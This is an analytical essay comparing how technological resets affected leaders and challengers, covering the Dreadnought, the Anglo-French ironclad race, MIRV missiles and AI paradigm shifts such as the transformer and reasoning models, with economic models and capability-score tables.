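Economists have studied the same choice in firms. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow compared a monopolist that nobody could challenge with an inventor who could license a new process to a competitive industry. He found that the monopolist gains less from the invention because part of its new profit only replaces profit it was already making, which is now called the replacement effect.

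For example, suppose nobody will buy a machine at £100, and each £1 off the price sells one more a year. A monopolist that makes the machine for £60 would charge £80, sell 20 and earn £400 a year. If a new process cut the cost to £50, it would charge £75, sell 25 and earn £625, a gain of £225. In a competitive industry, the machine would sell for £60 and buyers would take 40. An outside inventor could charge the manufacturers up to £10 a machine to use the process and earn up to £400 a year, compared with the monopolist's gain of £225 from the same invention.

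Arrow assumed that the monopolist faces no threat of entry. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped this assumption in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer compete for the same patent, both know what it will cost, and the firm that spends more is sure to win. In the example, if the newcomer wins, the two firms share the market, the price falls to £70, and each earns the profit shown in the last row.

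| Who gets the new process | Monopolist's yearly profit | Newcomer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £400 | 0 |
| Monopolist | £625 | 0 |
| Newcomer | £100 | £400 |

The monopolist will now earn £625 if it gets the patent and £100 if the newcomer does, so the patent is worth £525 to it and only £400 to the newcomer. It will therefore outbid the newcomer, even though it would have gained only £225 from the process if nobody else had wanted it. This is pre-emption, which means making a breakthrough because a rival would otherwise make it. The result depends on competition reducing total profit, here from the £625 the monopolist would earn alone to the £500 the two firms would earn together.

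Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent can again be slower than the newcomer when the date of success is uncertain and the invention is good enough to wipe out the old product. Every extra pound the incumbent spends on research may bring forward the end of its existing profits, while the newcomer has no such profits to lose. This matters less for battleships, whose timing was easier to predict because parliaments voted the money in public and naval attachés knew roughly how long each country took to build a ship.

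The Admiralty's position was much closer to the one in Gilbert and Newbery's model than to the one in Arrow's, since several navies were working on the same design. In the last section's model, too, moving first gained the leader far more when a rival would otherwise have moved than when nobody would. But Gilbert and Newbery's important assumption that a patent keeps the loser out does not fit, because a navy that came second could copy the ship. Britain was therefore competing only for a head start. Profit aside, Britain also had more at stake than Germany because it depended far more on food from overseas.

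A third model predicts that leaders lose their position because they refuse new technology. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993), by Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon, describes two countries whose firms become more productive as their country gains experience with a method. Then a new method appears that will eventually be better but at first is not, at least for a country skilled in the old one.

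Suppose workers in the leading country earn £10 a week and make ten units each, at a cost of £1 a unit. Workers in the poorer country earn £6 and make five units, at £1.20 a unit. With a new method, workers in either country would make eight units a week at first. The cost would rise to £1.25 in the leading country, so no firm there switches. In the poorer country it would fall to 75p, so firms switch and undercut the leader. After some years of practice, their workers make 20 units each, and at the old wage the cost is 30p. The leading country's experience with the old method is now useless, and it has no experience with the new one.

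Almost nothing in this model fits Dreadnought. The new battleship was better from its first day at sea, and Portsmouth's experience of building old battleships was very useful for building new ones. Germany didn't have lower costs either, as it had been paying more per ton than Britain. The model also assumes firms too small to care about the country's future skills, but the Admiralty was a single buyer that could plan years ahead.

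Submarines are a better example. Early ones were slow and unreliable, and a navy with a large battle fleet had little reason to want them, but they appealed to a weaker navy that could not afford battleships. France adopted them earlier and more eagerly than Britain. Even here, the leader did not behave as the model predicts. The Royal Navy ordered its first submarines in 1900, and Fisher became one of their strongest supporters.

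In his 1958 essay on arms races, Huntington distinguishes races of quantity, in which each side adds more of the same weapon, from races of quality, in which each side replaces its weapons with better ones. He thought races of quantity were more likely to end in war because they take a growing share of each country's money and men and can give one side a lasting lead. A race of quality is more a contest between the two sides' designers and laboratories, and it need not cost more each year.

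A leader cannot keep a race to quantity alone if other countries are free to innovate, which weakens the argument that Britain, as the richer country, should have competed on quantity and was foolish to change the terms. Dreadnought also changed the kind of race less than that argument assumes. Once both navies had the new type, they mostly competed in numbers again, while the ships also grew larger and more expensive. Britain therefore had to pay for both quantity and quality, and its naval budget rose from £31.4 million in 1907–8 to more than £50 million in 1914–15.

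### Historians on Fisher's target

Historians disagree about whether Fisher built Dreadnought with Germany in mind, and about whether it was the ship he most wanted. In Marder's account, Fisher reorganised the navy to meet the German threat, and Dreadnought was a sensible way to take the lead in a change that was coming anyway.

Jon Sumida gave a very different explanation in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989). Armoured cruisers, the large fast ships that protected trade, had become nearly as expensive as battleships, and Britain could not go on buying enough of both. Fisher wanted to replace both types with the battlecruiser, a fast ship with heavy guns that relied on speed and accurate long-range fire for protection. In Sumida's view, Dreadnought was a compromise with colleagues who still wanted battleships. Nicholas Lambert went further in *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* (1999),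 arguing that Fisher meant to defend home waters with submarines and torpedo craft and to use battlecruisers to protect the empire's sea routes.

Matthew Seligmann has brought Germany back into the argument. In *The Royal Navy and the German Threat* (2012), he shows that from soon after 1900 the Admiralty worried that Germany would arm its fast Atlantic liners and use them to attack British merchant ships. He sees the first battlecruisers partly as a response to this threat, since they were fast enough to catch a liner. On this account, Fisher could prefer battlecruisers and still have Germany in mind.

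In *The Origins of the Dreadnought Revolution* (1991), Charles Fairbanks surveyed the older explanations and criticised historians for reading later concerns, especially long-range gunnery and the naval race with Germany, back into the decisions of 1904 and 1905. He also thought they had paid too much attention to *Dreadnought* and too little to the battlecruisers that Fisher ordered with it.

The building programme supports Sumida and Fairbanks's view that Fisher preferred battlecruisers to battleships. Of the four capital ships Britain ordered in 1905, one was Dreadnought and three were battlecruisers. Late that year Fisher also proposed merging the two types into one fast, well-armoured ship, but the Admiralty rejected the idea.

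The dates suggest that Germany was not the only target. Fisher's committee finished its main work in February 1905 and reported in March, two months before Tsushima, when Britain still had to reckon with the Russian fleet. In October 1904 Russian warships had fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, and the two countries had nearly gone to war. When the Admiralty discussed its new Home Fleet in the autumn of 1906, it still regarded its shift in focus from France and Russia to Germany as recent.

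Fisher's statements do not settle the matter, because he said whatever would get him the result he wanted. In the spring of 1905 he warned the foreign secretary that a German port in Morocco would be vitally harmful to Britain. He told an official in the same ministry that "of course it is all rot" but that he was going to say it anyway. His talk of cost effectiveness in January 1907 deserves some of the same suspicion, because he served a government that wanted to hear about savings.

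Fisher probably wanted a cheaper navy that could beat anyone, and Germany probably became the main enemy while the ship was under construction. Which rival the ship was meant to beat matters for judging the decision, because Britain's head start differed greatly between rivals. France laid down its first dreadnought in 1910 and did not have it in service until late 1913, nearly seven years after Britain. Russia's first dreadnoughts joined the fleet after the war had begun. Dreadnought was a great success against these two navies, which the two-power standard had been designed for. Germany was the dangerous exception because it could copy the ship in about three years.

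### What waiting would have cost

If Britain had strictly followed Walker's rule in 1905, it would hardly have waited. A foreign power, Japan, began a ship with twelve planned 12-inch guns that May, the same month Portsmouth started collecting material for Dreadnought. But Japan was an ally, and the Admiralty could reasonably have waited for a more dangerous rival.

If the Admiralty had waited until the Americans laid their two keels in December 1906, it would still have finished first. Britain laid the keel of Bellerophon, its second dreadnought battleship, that same month, and the ship entered service in February 1909. Michigan, the first of the American pair to enter service, did so in January 1910. Lloyd George was right about this case, because the Americans built too slowly to take advantage of a late British start.

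Waiting would have left Britain with fewer ships of the new types. By December 1906 it had built Dreadnought and begun three battlecruisers. Without those four ships, and with Germany building as it actually did, Britain would have had six ships of the new types built or under construction at the end of 1908, and Germany nine. By August 1914 Britain's lead in finished ships would have been 25 to 18 instead of 29 to 18, unless it had made up the difference later. The loss would have been smaller than these figures suggest, since the money would have bought other ships, perhaps two more Lord Nelsons and some armoured cruisers. But armoured cruisers aged badly. A single submarine sank three in one morning in September 1914, and German battlecruisers and battleships destroyed three more at Jutland.

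The critics' strongest argument is that Germany might also have built more slowly if Britain had waited. Tirpitz had been reluctant to build larger ships, and as long as nobody else built a dreadnought, he could have kept adding two modest battleships a year to a fleet far behind Britain's. The British would have kept the full value of their older ships while the Germans spent money on ships that were about to become obsolete.

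That could have lasted only until the American and Japanese ships were close to completion. Germany could not have kept building ships with four heavy guns while the United States had ships with eight. It would probably have begun dreadnoughts by 1908 or 1909, a year or two later than it did. Britain would then have had to notice the change and fund a large programme immediately, under a cabinet that was reluctant to pay for ships even in the real 1908.

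Britain could probably have safely waited a year or so, but it would have gained little. Its older ships would have kept their full value for two or three more years, but nobody fought the Royal Navy in those years. Britain would also have given up its first four modern ships and relied on its politicians to act quickly. The Admiralty was right to go first. It made a serious mistake in December 1907, when it asked for too few ships for the following year and gave up most of its head start.

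## Two other resets: the ironclad and the multiple-warhead missile

In 1905 Britain had the larger fleet and the stronger shipyards, and it moved first by building Dreadnought. It had the same advantages in 1858, but France moved first by armouring a seagoing warship with iron. In 1970 the United States had more long-range nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union and moved first by putting several warheads on one missile, but the Soviet Union had bigger missiles and was adding to them faster. Comparing these cases with Dreadnought helps separate the effect of moving first from the effect of productive strength. Two cases picked for their contrast are not a fair sample of all resets, so they cannot show how often either factor decides the outcome.

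### La Gloire and the wooden fleet

The switch from sail to steam had already cut Britain's lead over France. In the mid-1850s Britain had about 70 sailing battleships to France's 35, but both navies were by then having to start again with steam. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* gives Britain 58 wooden steam battleships in 1860 and France 49, a lead of only 1.2 to 1.

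Iron armour threatened even that. Explosive shells could wreck a wooden ship, but in October 1855, during the Crimean War, French floating batteries (slow, armoured gun platforms) bombarded a Russian fort and took many shell hits without serious damage. In March 1858 the Toulon dockyard began La Gloire, an armoured seagoing ship. Its designer, Henri Dupuy de Lôme, covered a wooden steam frigate from end to end with about 4.5 inches of iron and gave it 36 guns. *The Great Race* (Breemer, 2011) quotes his promise that one such ship in a wooden fleet would be like a lion in a flock of sheep.

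If that was right, a wooden battleship had almost no value left in a fleet action. It kept more value elsewhere, because the early ironclads were poor ships for long voyages and Britain still needed wooden ships to protect its trade and colonies.

France's emperor, Napoleon III, does not seem to have wanted a war. Andrew Lambert argues that the emperor hoped to frighten Britain into supporting his plans to redraw the map of Europe. His ironclads therefore had to look dangerous, above all to British dockyards such as Portsmouth, whose forts had guns too small to damage armour. The ships could be cheap, and most had wooden hulls.

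### How Britain replied

The Admiralty ordered HMS Warrior in May 1859, after Walker had advised it to match the French at once. Warrior had an iron hull, displaced about 9,100 tons to La Gloire's 5,600, and was slightly faster. The Prime Minister, Lord Palmerston, thought it inferior to the French ship because its armour covered only 56% of its length. Warrior entered service in October 1861, 14 months after La Gloire.

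Britain then ordered a sister ship and two smaller, slower ironclads before the end of 1859, but started building no ironclads in 1860 because the Admiralty wanted to try Warrior at sea first. In November 1860 France ordered ten more. When the British naval attaché confirmed the order in February 1861, the admirals on the Admiralty board warned that France might control the Channel by the spring of 1862. The Duke of Somerset, the naval minister, feared that by the summer of 1862 France would have 16 ironclads to Britain's seven.

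Like the forecasts of 1909, this one was wrong because it assumed that the rival's yards would work at full speed. At the end of August 1862 France had only six seagoing ironclads in service. But Britain had just two, so France did briefly lead, and by a larger proportion than Somerset had feared.

Britain's quickest remedy was to convert wooden battleships it had already begun building. In 1861 nine stood unfinished in the royal dockyards, with seasoned timber and, in most cases, engines. That May and June the Admiralty ordered five of them converted into ironclads, and it eventually converted seven. The first, Royal Oak, was ready in May 1863, almost two years before any of the ten French ships ordered in 1860. In September 1861 the Admiralty also ordered three iron-hulled ships of the Minotaur class, which were even larger than Warrior.

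The next table compares two counts of ironclads in service. The first uses Lambert's completion dates and leaves out coastal vessels and the small ironclads he mentions separately. The second is StrategyPage's.

| End of year | France, seagoing | Britain, seagoing | France, StrategyPage | Britain, StrategyPage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1861 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1862 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
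| 1863 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1864 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| 1865 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| 1866 | 12 | 14 | 10 | 21 |
| 1867 | 16 | 17 | 15 | 24 |
| 1868 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 27 |

According to StrategyPage, Britain had twice as many ironclads as France by 1864. Its British total probably includes coastal and small ships, while its French total is too low to include the floating batteries. Among seagoing ships, Britain took a narrow lead in 1864, lost it in 1865 when five of the French ships ordered in 1860 arrived together, and did not gain a clear lead until 1868. The British writer Robert Main made much the same judgement in an 1866 article (reproduced in Warshipsresearch, 2011), writing that the French "in numbers" were "hardly inferior to us", though several of their ships were plainly weaker than Britain's.

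### Why the French lead did not last

Britain could build iron ships in quantity and France could not. In 1858 Britain produced more than four times as much pig iron as France, which made 872,000 tonnes. Breemer points out that an iron-hulled La Gloire would have needed only about 2,000 tonnes, so a shortage of iron cannot explain the wooden hull. He is right about a single ship, but a fleet also needs yards that can work iron. According to Lambert, the wooden ironclads appealed to France partly because they needed no new facilities. In 1860 the Admiralty's spokesman told colleagues that British commercial yards could build iron ships "in almost any numbers".

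Money also mattered. Napoleon III had paid for his navy partly by raising extra funds without asking the legislature, a power he gave up in December 1861. The ten ships of 1860 then took four to seven years to finish. The British effort was cheap by comparison. Britain ordered about four ironclads a year, at a total cost of roughly £1 million, in place of wooden ships that would have cost at least £600,000. The difference was under 4% of an average year's naval budget.

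British ships were also better armed and armoured. British plate was at least 25% stronger than French plate, and by the end of 1863 a new six-ton gun could pierce any French ironclad, while the French navy's converted older guns could do little damage to British armour. Some of this advantage came from Somerset's decision to hold back orders while engineers tested guns and armour, so the later British ships gained from two or three years of trials.

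Waiting was riskier than Lambert allows. He argues that Palmerston neutralised the French ships by fortifying the dockyards, but he also notes that little of the fortification was finished when Palmerston died in 1865. In the summer of 1862 Britain's security depended on two finished ironclads, a large wooden fleet and Napoleon III's reluctance to fight.

The stock-and-rate rule gets the direction right. Britain began 20 seagoing ironclads between May 1859 and the end of 1863, or 4.3 a year. France began 16 between March 1858 and the end of 1863, or 2.8 a year. Britain's advantage in building rate, about 1.6 to 1, was larger than its 1.2 to 1 advantage in wooden steam battleships, so a reset should have helped it eventually, despite France's head start. If wooden ships were worth nothing, the formula predicts that Britain would regain its old ratio, in ships begun, after a little over five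 years, and it did so in 1863.

The agreement is partly circular, since the building rates come from what the two countries ended up doing. An observer in 1858 could have compared iron production and shipyards but could not have known that Napoleon would give up. The rule also counts Minotaur and La Gloire as one ship each, which leaves out much of Britain's advantage. It fits less well when applied to ships in service. By that count Britain went above its old ratio in 1864, fell back below it, and passed it for good only in 1868, because the Admiralty had stopped hurrying. The Minotaur-class ship Agincourt left its building dock in March 1865 and was not ready for sea until December 1868.

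### How one missile came to carry several warheads

The first intercontinental missiles carried one nuclear warhead each. By the mid-1960s some American submarine missiles carried three, but these fell in a cluster around a single target. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, is a warhead that a missile can aim separately from the others it carries.

The missile's main engines burn for only a few minutes and leave a small final stage, the "bus", coasting above the atmosphere. The bus has its own guidance and small thrusters. It steers onto a path to the first target and releases a warhead, which stays on that path because there is no air to disturb it. The bus then changes its speed and direction slightly and releases the next warhead on a different path. At intercontinental range, a change of one metre per second moves the point of impact by several kilometres.

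Fitting several warheads on one missile required smaller warheads. The American Minuteman II carried one warhead of about 1.2 megatons. Its successor, Minuteman III, carried three of about 170 kilotons each, which gave it less than half the total explosive power but let it attack three targets.

The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American records, gives two reasons for their appeal. They were a cheap way to add firepower after the United States had stopped building land-based missiles at 1,054, and they could swamp a Soviet missile defence with more warheads than it could shoot down. A 1972 treaty limited missile defences so tightly that the second reason mostly no longer applied, but the new missiles were already entering service. The Air Force had put the first Minuteman IIIs in silos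 in 1970, and the Navy had deployed Poseidon, a submarine missile that carried about ten warheads, in 1971.

The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and 1975 on three new land-based missiles, which NATO called the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19. They carried four, eight (later ten) and six warheads respectively. The SS-18 had a payload of up to 8.8 tonnes, compared with 1.15 tonnes for Minuteman III.

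### What each side gained

In the table below, the totals up to 1980 are the Pentagon's rounded estimates. The other figures are approximations based on the number of each type of missile in service. "Payload" is the total weight that a country's land-based missiles could send towards their targets.

| Year | US warheads on land-based missiles | Soviet warheads on land-based missiles | All US long-range warheads | All Soviet long-range warheads | US payload (tonnes) | Soviet payload (tonnes) |
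|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,050 | 1,300 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 2,000–3,000 |
| 1975 | 2,150 | 1,600–2,000 | 8,500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1980 | 2,150 | 4,500 | 9,200 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1985 | 2,100 | 6,400 | 10,000–12,000 | 9,000–10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The United States had 2.2 long-range warheads for every Soviet one in 1970 and 3.4 in 1975. The ratio then fell to 1.5 in 1980 and to not much above 1 in 1985. Most American warheads were on submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in warheads on land-based missiles in the second half of the 1970s and had three times as many of them by 1985.

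The Soviet Union had built very large missiles in the 1960s, each with a single huge warhead. This wasted payload, because one warhead can destroy only one missile silo however powerful it is. MIRVs let Soviet engineers divide that payload among eight or ten warheads. Large missiles, whose value had been doubtful, therefore became the most important asset carried over from before 1970.

The United States compares better on missiles with MIRVs. In June 1979, when the two governments exchanged figures for the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), it had 1,046 such missiles on land and at sea and the Soviet Union had 752. Total warhead stockpiles are a poor guide because they include short-range weapons. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles* shows the Soviet total rising from 19,235 in 1975 to 38,582 in 1985, well past the American total, but only about a quarter of the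 Soviet warheads in 1985 could reach the United States from Soviet territory or submarines.

### Kissinger's second thoughts

The United States could have tried to ban MIRVs before the Soviet Union had any. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the American arms control agency, argued for a ban and warned that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would divert the arms race towards it. His agency had estimated that the large Soviet missile of the time could carry eight warheads by 1978. President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, went ahead with MIRVs, partly because they expected the American technical lead to last. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, allowed the Soviet Union more land-based missiles, 1,607 to 1,054, and more submarine missiles, 740 to 656, but did not limit MIRVs. Kissinger told senators, correctly, that the United States would keep its lead in warheads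 for the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

He was less sure two years later. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), he said in a press briefing on 3 December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully in 1969 and 1970". In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs.

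Michael Krepon, the arms control specialist who collected these remarks, thinks Kissinger probably had thought the problem through. In July 1970 Kissinger told Nixon in a memo that American land-based missiles would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. The two men also disagree about whether a ban was possible. In a March 1983 essay in Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger wrote that the Soviet side had ignored American hints about a ban. Krepon replies that Washington attached conditions it knew Moscow would refuse, including inspections of Soviet air-defence sites. He cites the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled Kissinger joking that Moscow was clever to propose banning something that only the Americans had.

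Krepon's account is more convincing, since Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the American offer would give the government a good public position. Even so, the Soviet Union might well have rejected a fairer offer, because it had not yet tested a MIRV and would have been giving up a weapon that its rival had already mastered. Kissinger also had a reason to want MIRVs at the time, as the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year and Congress had funded no other response.

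### The "window of vulnerability"

With one warhead on each missile, a surprise attack on missile silos made little sense. An attacker would probably aim two warheads at each silo in case one failed. To attack the 1,054 American silos, the Soviet Union would have needed 2,108 missiles, more than it had on land. With ten warheads on each missile, it would have needed only 211. The Department of Defense's official history of the 1970s gives a similar figure of a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles.

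Many American analysts, including Kissinger, concluded in the late 1970s that the United States was entering a "window of vulnerability", when the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles in one strike. *Soviet Vulnerabilities*, a sceptical 1981 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Kissinger expected five to seven dangerous years and that no Soviet authority had endorsed the theory.

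The danger depended more on accuracy than on the number of warheads. Silos are hard concrete structures, so a warhead has to land close to one to destroy it. By the usual approximation, the chance of destroying a silo depends on *Y*^(2/3)/*d*², where *Y* is the explosive power and *d* is the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance therefore helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. If each warhead has a 60% chance of destroying its silo, two warheads per silo leave 16% of the silos standing, or about 170 of the 1,054. If the chance is 30%, they leave 49%, or more than 500.

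Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, re-examined the Soviet programme and concluded that American officials had seriously overestimated what the missiles could do and that the window never existed. This is strong evidence about the 1970s, but later Soviet missiles were more accurate, so the threat to silos probably became real in the 1980s. Even then, an attack on the silos would not have disarmed the United States, which had about 5,000 warheads on submarines, many of them at sea where the Soviet navy could not reliably find them. Podvig nonetheless holds the fear of such an attack largely responsible for the American military build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

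### Where the rule works for missiles and where it fails

As the stock-and-rate rule predicts for a leader that goes first, the American lead grew during its head start of about four years and shrank when the Soviet Union began to build MIRVs. A rough comparison shows when the gain ran out. If neither side had deployed MIRVs, the United States would have kept about 4,000 long-range warheads, and the Soviet Union would have had about 2,600 after filling its missile quota under the 1972 agreement and adding its bombers. The American lead would then have been about 1.5 to 1, the same as the actual lead in 1980. MIRVs therefore gave the United States a larger lead than it would otherwise have had for most of the 1970s, and a smaller one afterwards.

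The formula does not predict that loss. The United States added about 900 warheads a year from 1970 to 1975, and the Soviet Union added about 700 a year from 1975 to 1980. At those rates, the American stock of 1970 represented 4.4 years of work and the Soviet stock 2.6. Even if the reset had made every old warhead worthless, the United States would have lost less than two years more work than the Soviet Union, and its four-year head start should have permanently made up for that difference.

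The formula fails because American growth almost stopped after 1975, slowing to about 140 warheads a year. The United States had by then fitted MIRVs to nearly all the missiles it meant to convert, the 1972 agreement stopped it from adding launchers, and its land-based missiles were too small to carry many more warheads. It was the richer country, but treaty limits and its own choices largely kept it from using its industrial advantage. Britain in 1909 faced no such limits and could order more ships.

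A ratio of warheads also leaves out the change that worried Kissinger, the greater reward for striking first. Two battleships are harder to destroy than one, but ten warheads on one missile in a known silo are as easy to destroy as one. MIRVs therefore increased that reward even as they gave both sides more warheads. In 1980 the United States had far more warheads than in 1970, but its land-based missiles were probably less safe. It eventually went back to one warhead on each of those missiles, and the Air Force finished converting the Minuteman III in 2014.

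## What new methods have made obsolete in AI, and what they have left

Navies expected a battleship to serve for about 20 years, and the American Air Force still keeps the type of missile it put in silos in 1970. AI companies' main product, the large language model, becomes outdated much faster. These programs learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. A model that leads the field one spring is usually well behind by the next.

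AI has also had changes that resemble Dreadnought, because they altered the main way AI systems gain capability. People in the field call such a change a paradigm shift, as distinct from progress made by doing more of the same. In 2017 Google published a new design for language models, the transformer, and in November 2022 a much smaller company, OpenAI, used it to launch ChatGPT. In September 2024 OpenAI released models that work through a problem step by step before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own four months later. How much the leader lost with each change depended on what it owned and how much of that still worked with the new method.

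### What an AI developer owns

Trained models are the closest thing a developer has to ships. A model doesn't wear out, but it loses value as rivals learn to make an equally good one for less money. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American developer, guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million can be matched for $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two. Its replacement cost halves every six months, while a battleship that wears out evenly over 20 years takes ten years to lose half its value. A change of method can reduce an old model's value further, though sometimes a developer can convert it, as the Admiralty converted half-built wooden battleships into ironclads in 1861.

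A model's training recipe is its design and the many choices about how to train it. Amodei writes that every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less computing power, usually by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and very occasionally 10. These discoveries are hard to keep secret because researchers publish papers and change jobs. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, argues that important ideas in AI now reach rivals in months or even weeks. A new method replaces only part of the recipe, since newer models still go through nearly all the older training first.

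Data has held its value better. Developers used much the same stock of internet text before and after both changes. The second change also created demand for training environments, which are sets of tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as programming problems with tests. Such material takes time to design and collect, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. A developer that had built good environments before 2024 would have seen their value rise.

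Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems, in practice supplied by specialised chips in large data centres. The same chips can train a model by the old method or the new one. They become outdated as faster chips appear, but this takes years. In December 2025 the US government let Nvidia, the main chip designer, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Modern War Institute notes that 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters still relied mainly on chips of that generation, although Nvidia was already selling a newer one.

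Staff knowledge is harder to value. Engineers take what they know to their next employer, and a specialist's knowledge quickly loses some of its value when the technique becomes outdated. But keeping thousands of chips working on one training run for months is a skill that is useful under any method. The Modern War Institute argues, as Gilli and Gilli did about stealth aircraft, that practical engineering know-how spreads more slowly than published ideas. It doesn't stay in one country, though. Nearly all of the roughly 200 people credited on DeepSeek's R1 model had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied nowhere else.

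A company can keep its users and their payments after losing its technical lead. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in November 2025, according to Quartz, after several other companies' models had passed OpenAI's. But switching is easy. *‘I’m not going back’* (Smith, 2025) reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had used ChatGPT daily for three years and gave it up after two hours with Google's Gemini 3. Benioff has a large audience, but he is only one user. Stronger evidence of trouble for OpenAI came from Android Authority's *New ChatGPT features on hold as Gemini chips away at OpenAI's lead* (2025), which reported that Gemini was catching up in active users by December and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to put new features aside and improve the main product.

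### Google, the transformer and ChatGPT

Earlier language models read a passage one word at a time. The transformer compares all the words with one another at once and learns which words affect each other's meaning. Chips can do those comparisons in parallel, so developers could train much larger models on much more text. Google's researchers described the design in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, and anyone could use it.

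By 2022 Google had nearly everything it needed to launch a chatbot. It had led AI research for years through two laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind (Fortune, 2025). It designed its own AI chips and ran some of the largest data centres in the world. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, told a conference in 2025 that the company had also been working on a chatbot internally, which became famous because a Google engineer thought it was sentient (NDTV). Google did not release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had a million users in five days.

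The replacement effect is the obvious explanation for Google's hesitation. Google makes most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and people who get an answer from a chatbot may not search. Mollman (2023), in *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*, gives some evidence for this, reporting that the head of Bard, Google's chatbot, told staff that it was a "collaborative A.I. service" and "not search". Google would want to keep the two products apart if it was worried about its search business. But it might also have said this because Bard often got facts wrong, and by then it had already decided to release Bard.

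Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave other reasons in a talk at Stanford in December 2025. According to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, he said that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little after the 2017 paper, and that it was too scared to offer chatbots to the public because they "say dumb things". Neither reason is about advertising, but Brin isn't a neutral witness, since a founder would probably rather admit to caution than to holding back a product to protect profits.

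The 2017 paper is stronger evidence on his side. If Google had thought that chatbots threatened its search business, it is unlikely to have published a method for building better ones. It behaved more like the Italian government in 1903, which let Cuniberti publish his design for an all-big-gun battleship after deciding not to pay for it. The replacement effect therefore explains little of the underinvestment. It may explain part of the reluctance to release, because a company with a trusted search engine had more to lose from wrong answers than a small laboratory did.

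OpenAI's launch removed Google's reason to wait, since a rival would now answer people's questions whatever Google did. Pichai later confirmed the urgency inside the company, which the press had called a "code red", according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Altman thinks Google was still too slow, and has said it could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025).

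Google's recovery shows up in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining a model's results on many tests into one score. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Unlike fleet sizes, the scores have no meaningful zero, so we can compare the differences between them but not their ratios.

| Date | Google model | Score | Best model from another company | Score | Google's lead |
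|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L | 114.7 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | −11.5 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 127.2 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | −1.6 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | o1 | 142.7 | +2.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | +2.8 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | −1.6 |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 154.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | −8.3 |

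Google reached first place 28 months after ChatGPT launched, not much less than the 34 months between the completion of Dreadnought and Nassau. Its leads in 2025 were short, and by July 2026 it was well behind again. The last row is a little unfair to Google because Flash is its line of smaller, faster models.

Briefly's *Sergey Brin, who came back to Google to work on Gemini* reports that Brin credited the recovery to Google's long investment in neural-network research, its custom chips and its data centres, all of which are carry-over assets. "Very few have that scale," he said. Analysts cited by Quartz also credited the search business, which may have slowed Google down in 2022 but gave Gemini 3 a huge audience from its first day in 2025.

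### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. A short second stage, post-training, then taught the model to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

Reasoning models changed the second stage by using reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding success. The developer gives the model a large set of problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, showing its working, and training then makes it more likely to write the kind of working that led to right answers. After many rounds of this, the model writes long chains of steps before it answers, and it gets far more hard problems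 right.

| Model | Developer | Released | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | ordinary | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | reasoning | 135.8 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | reasoning | 136.6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | reasoning | 142.7 |
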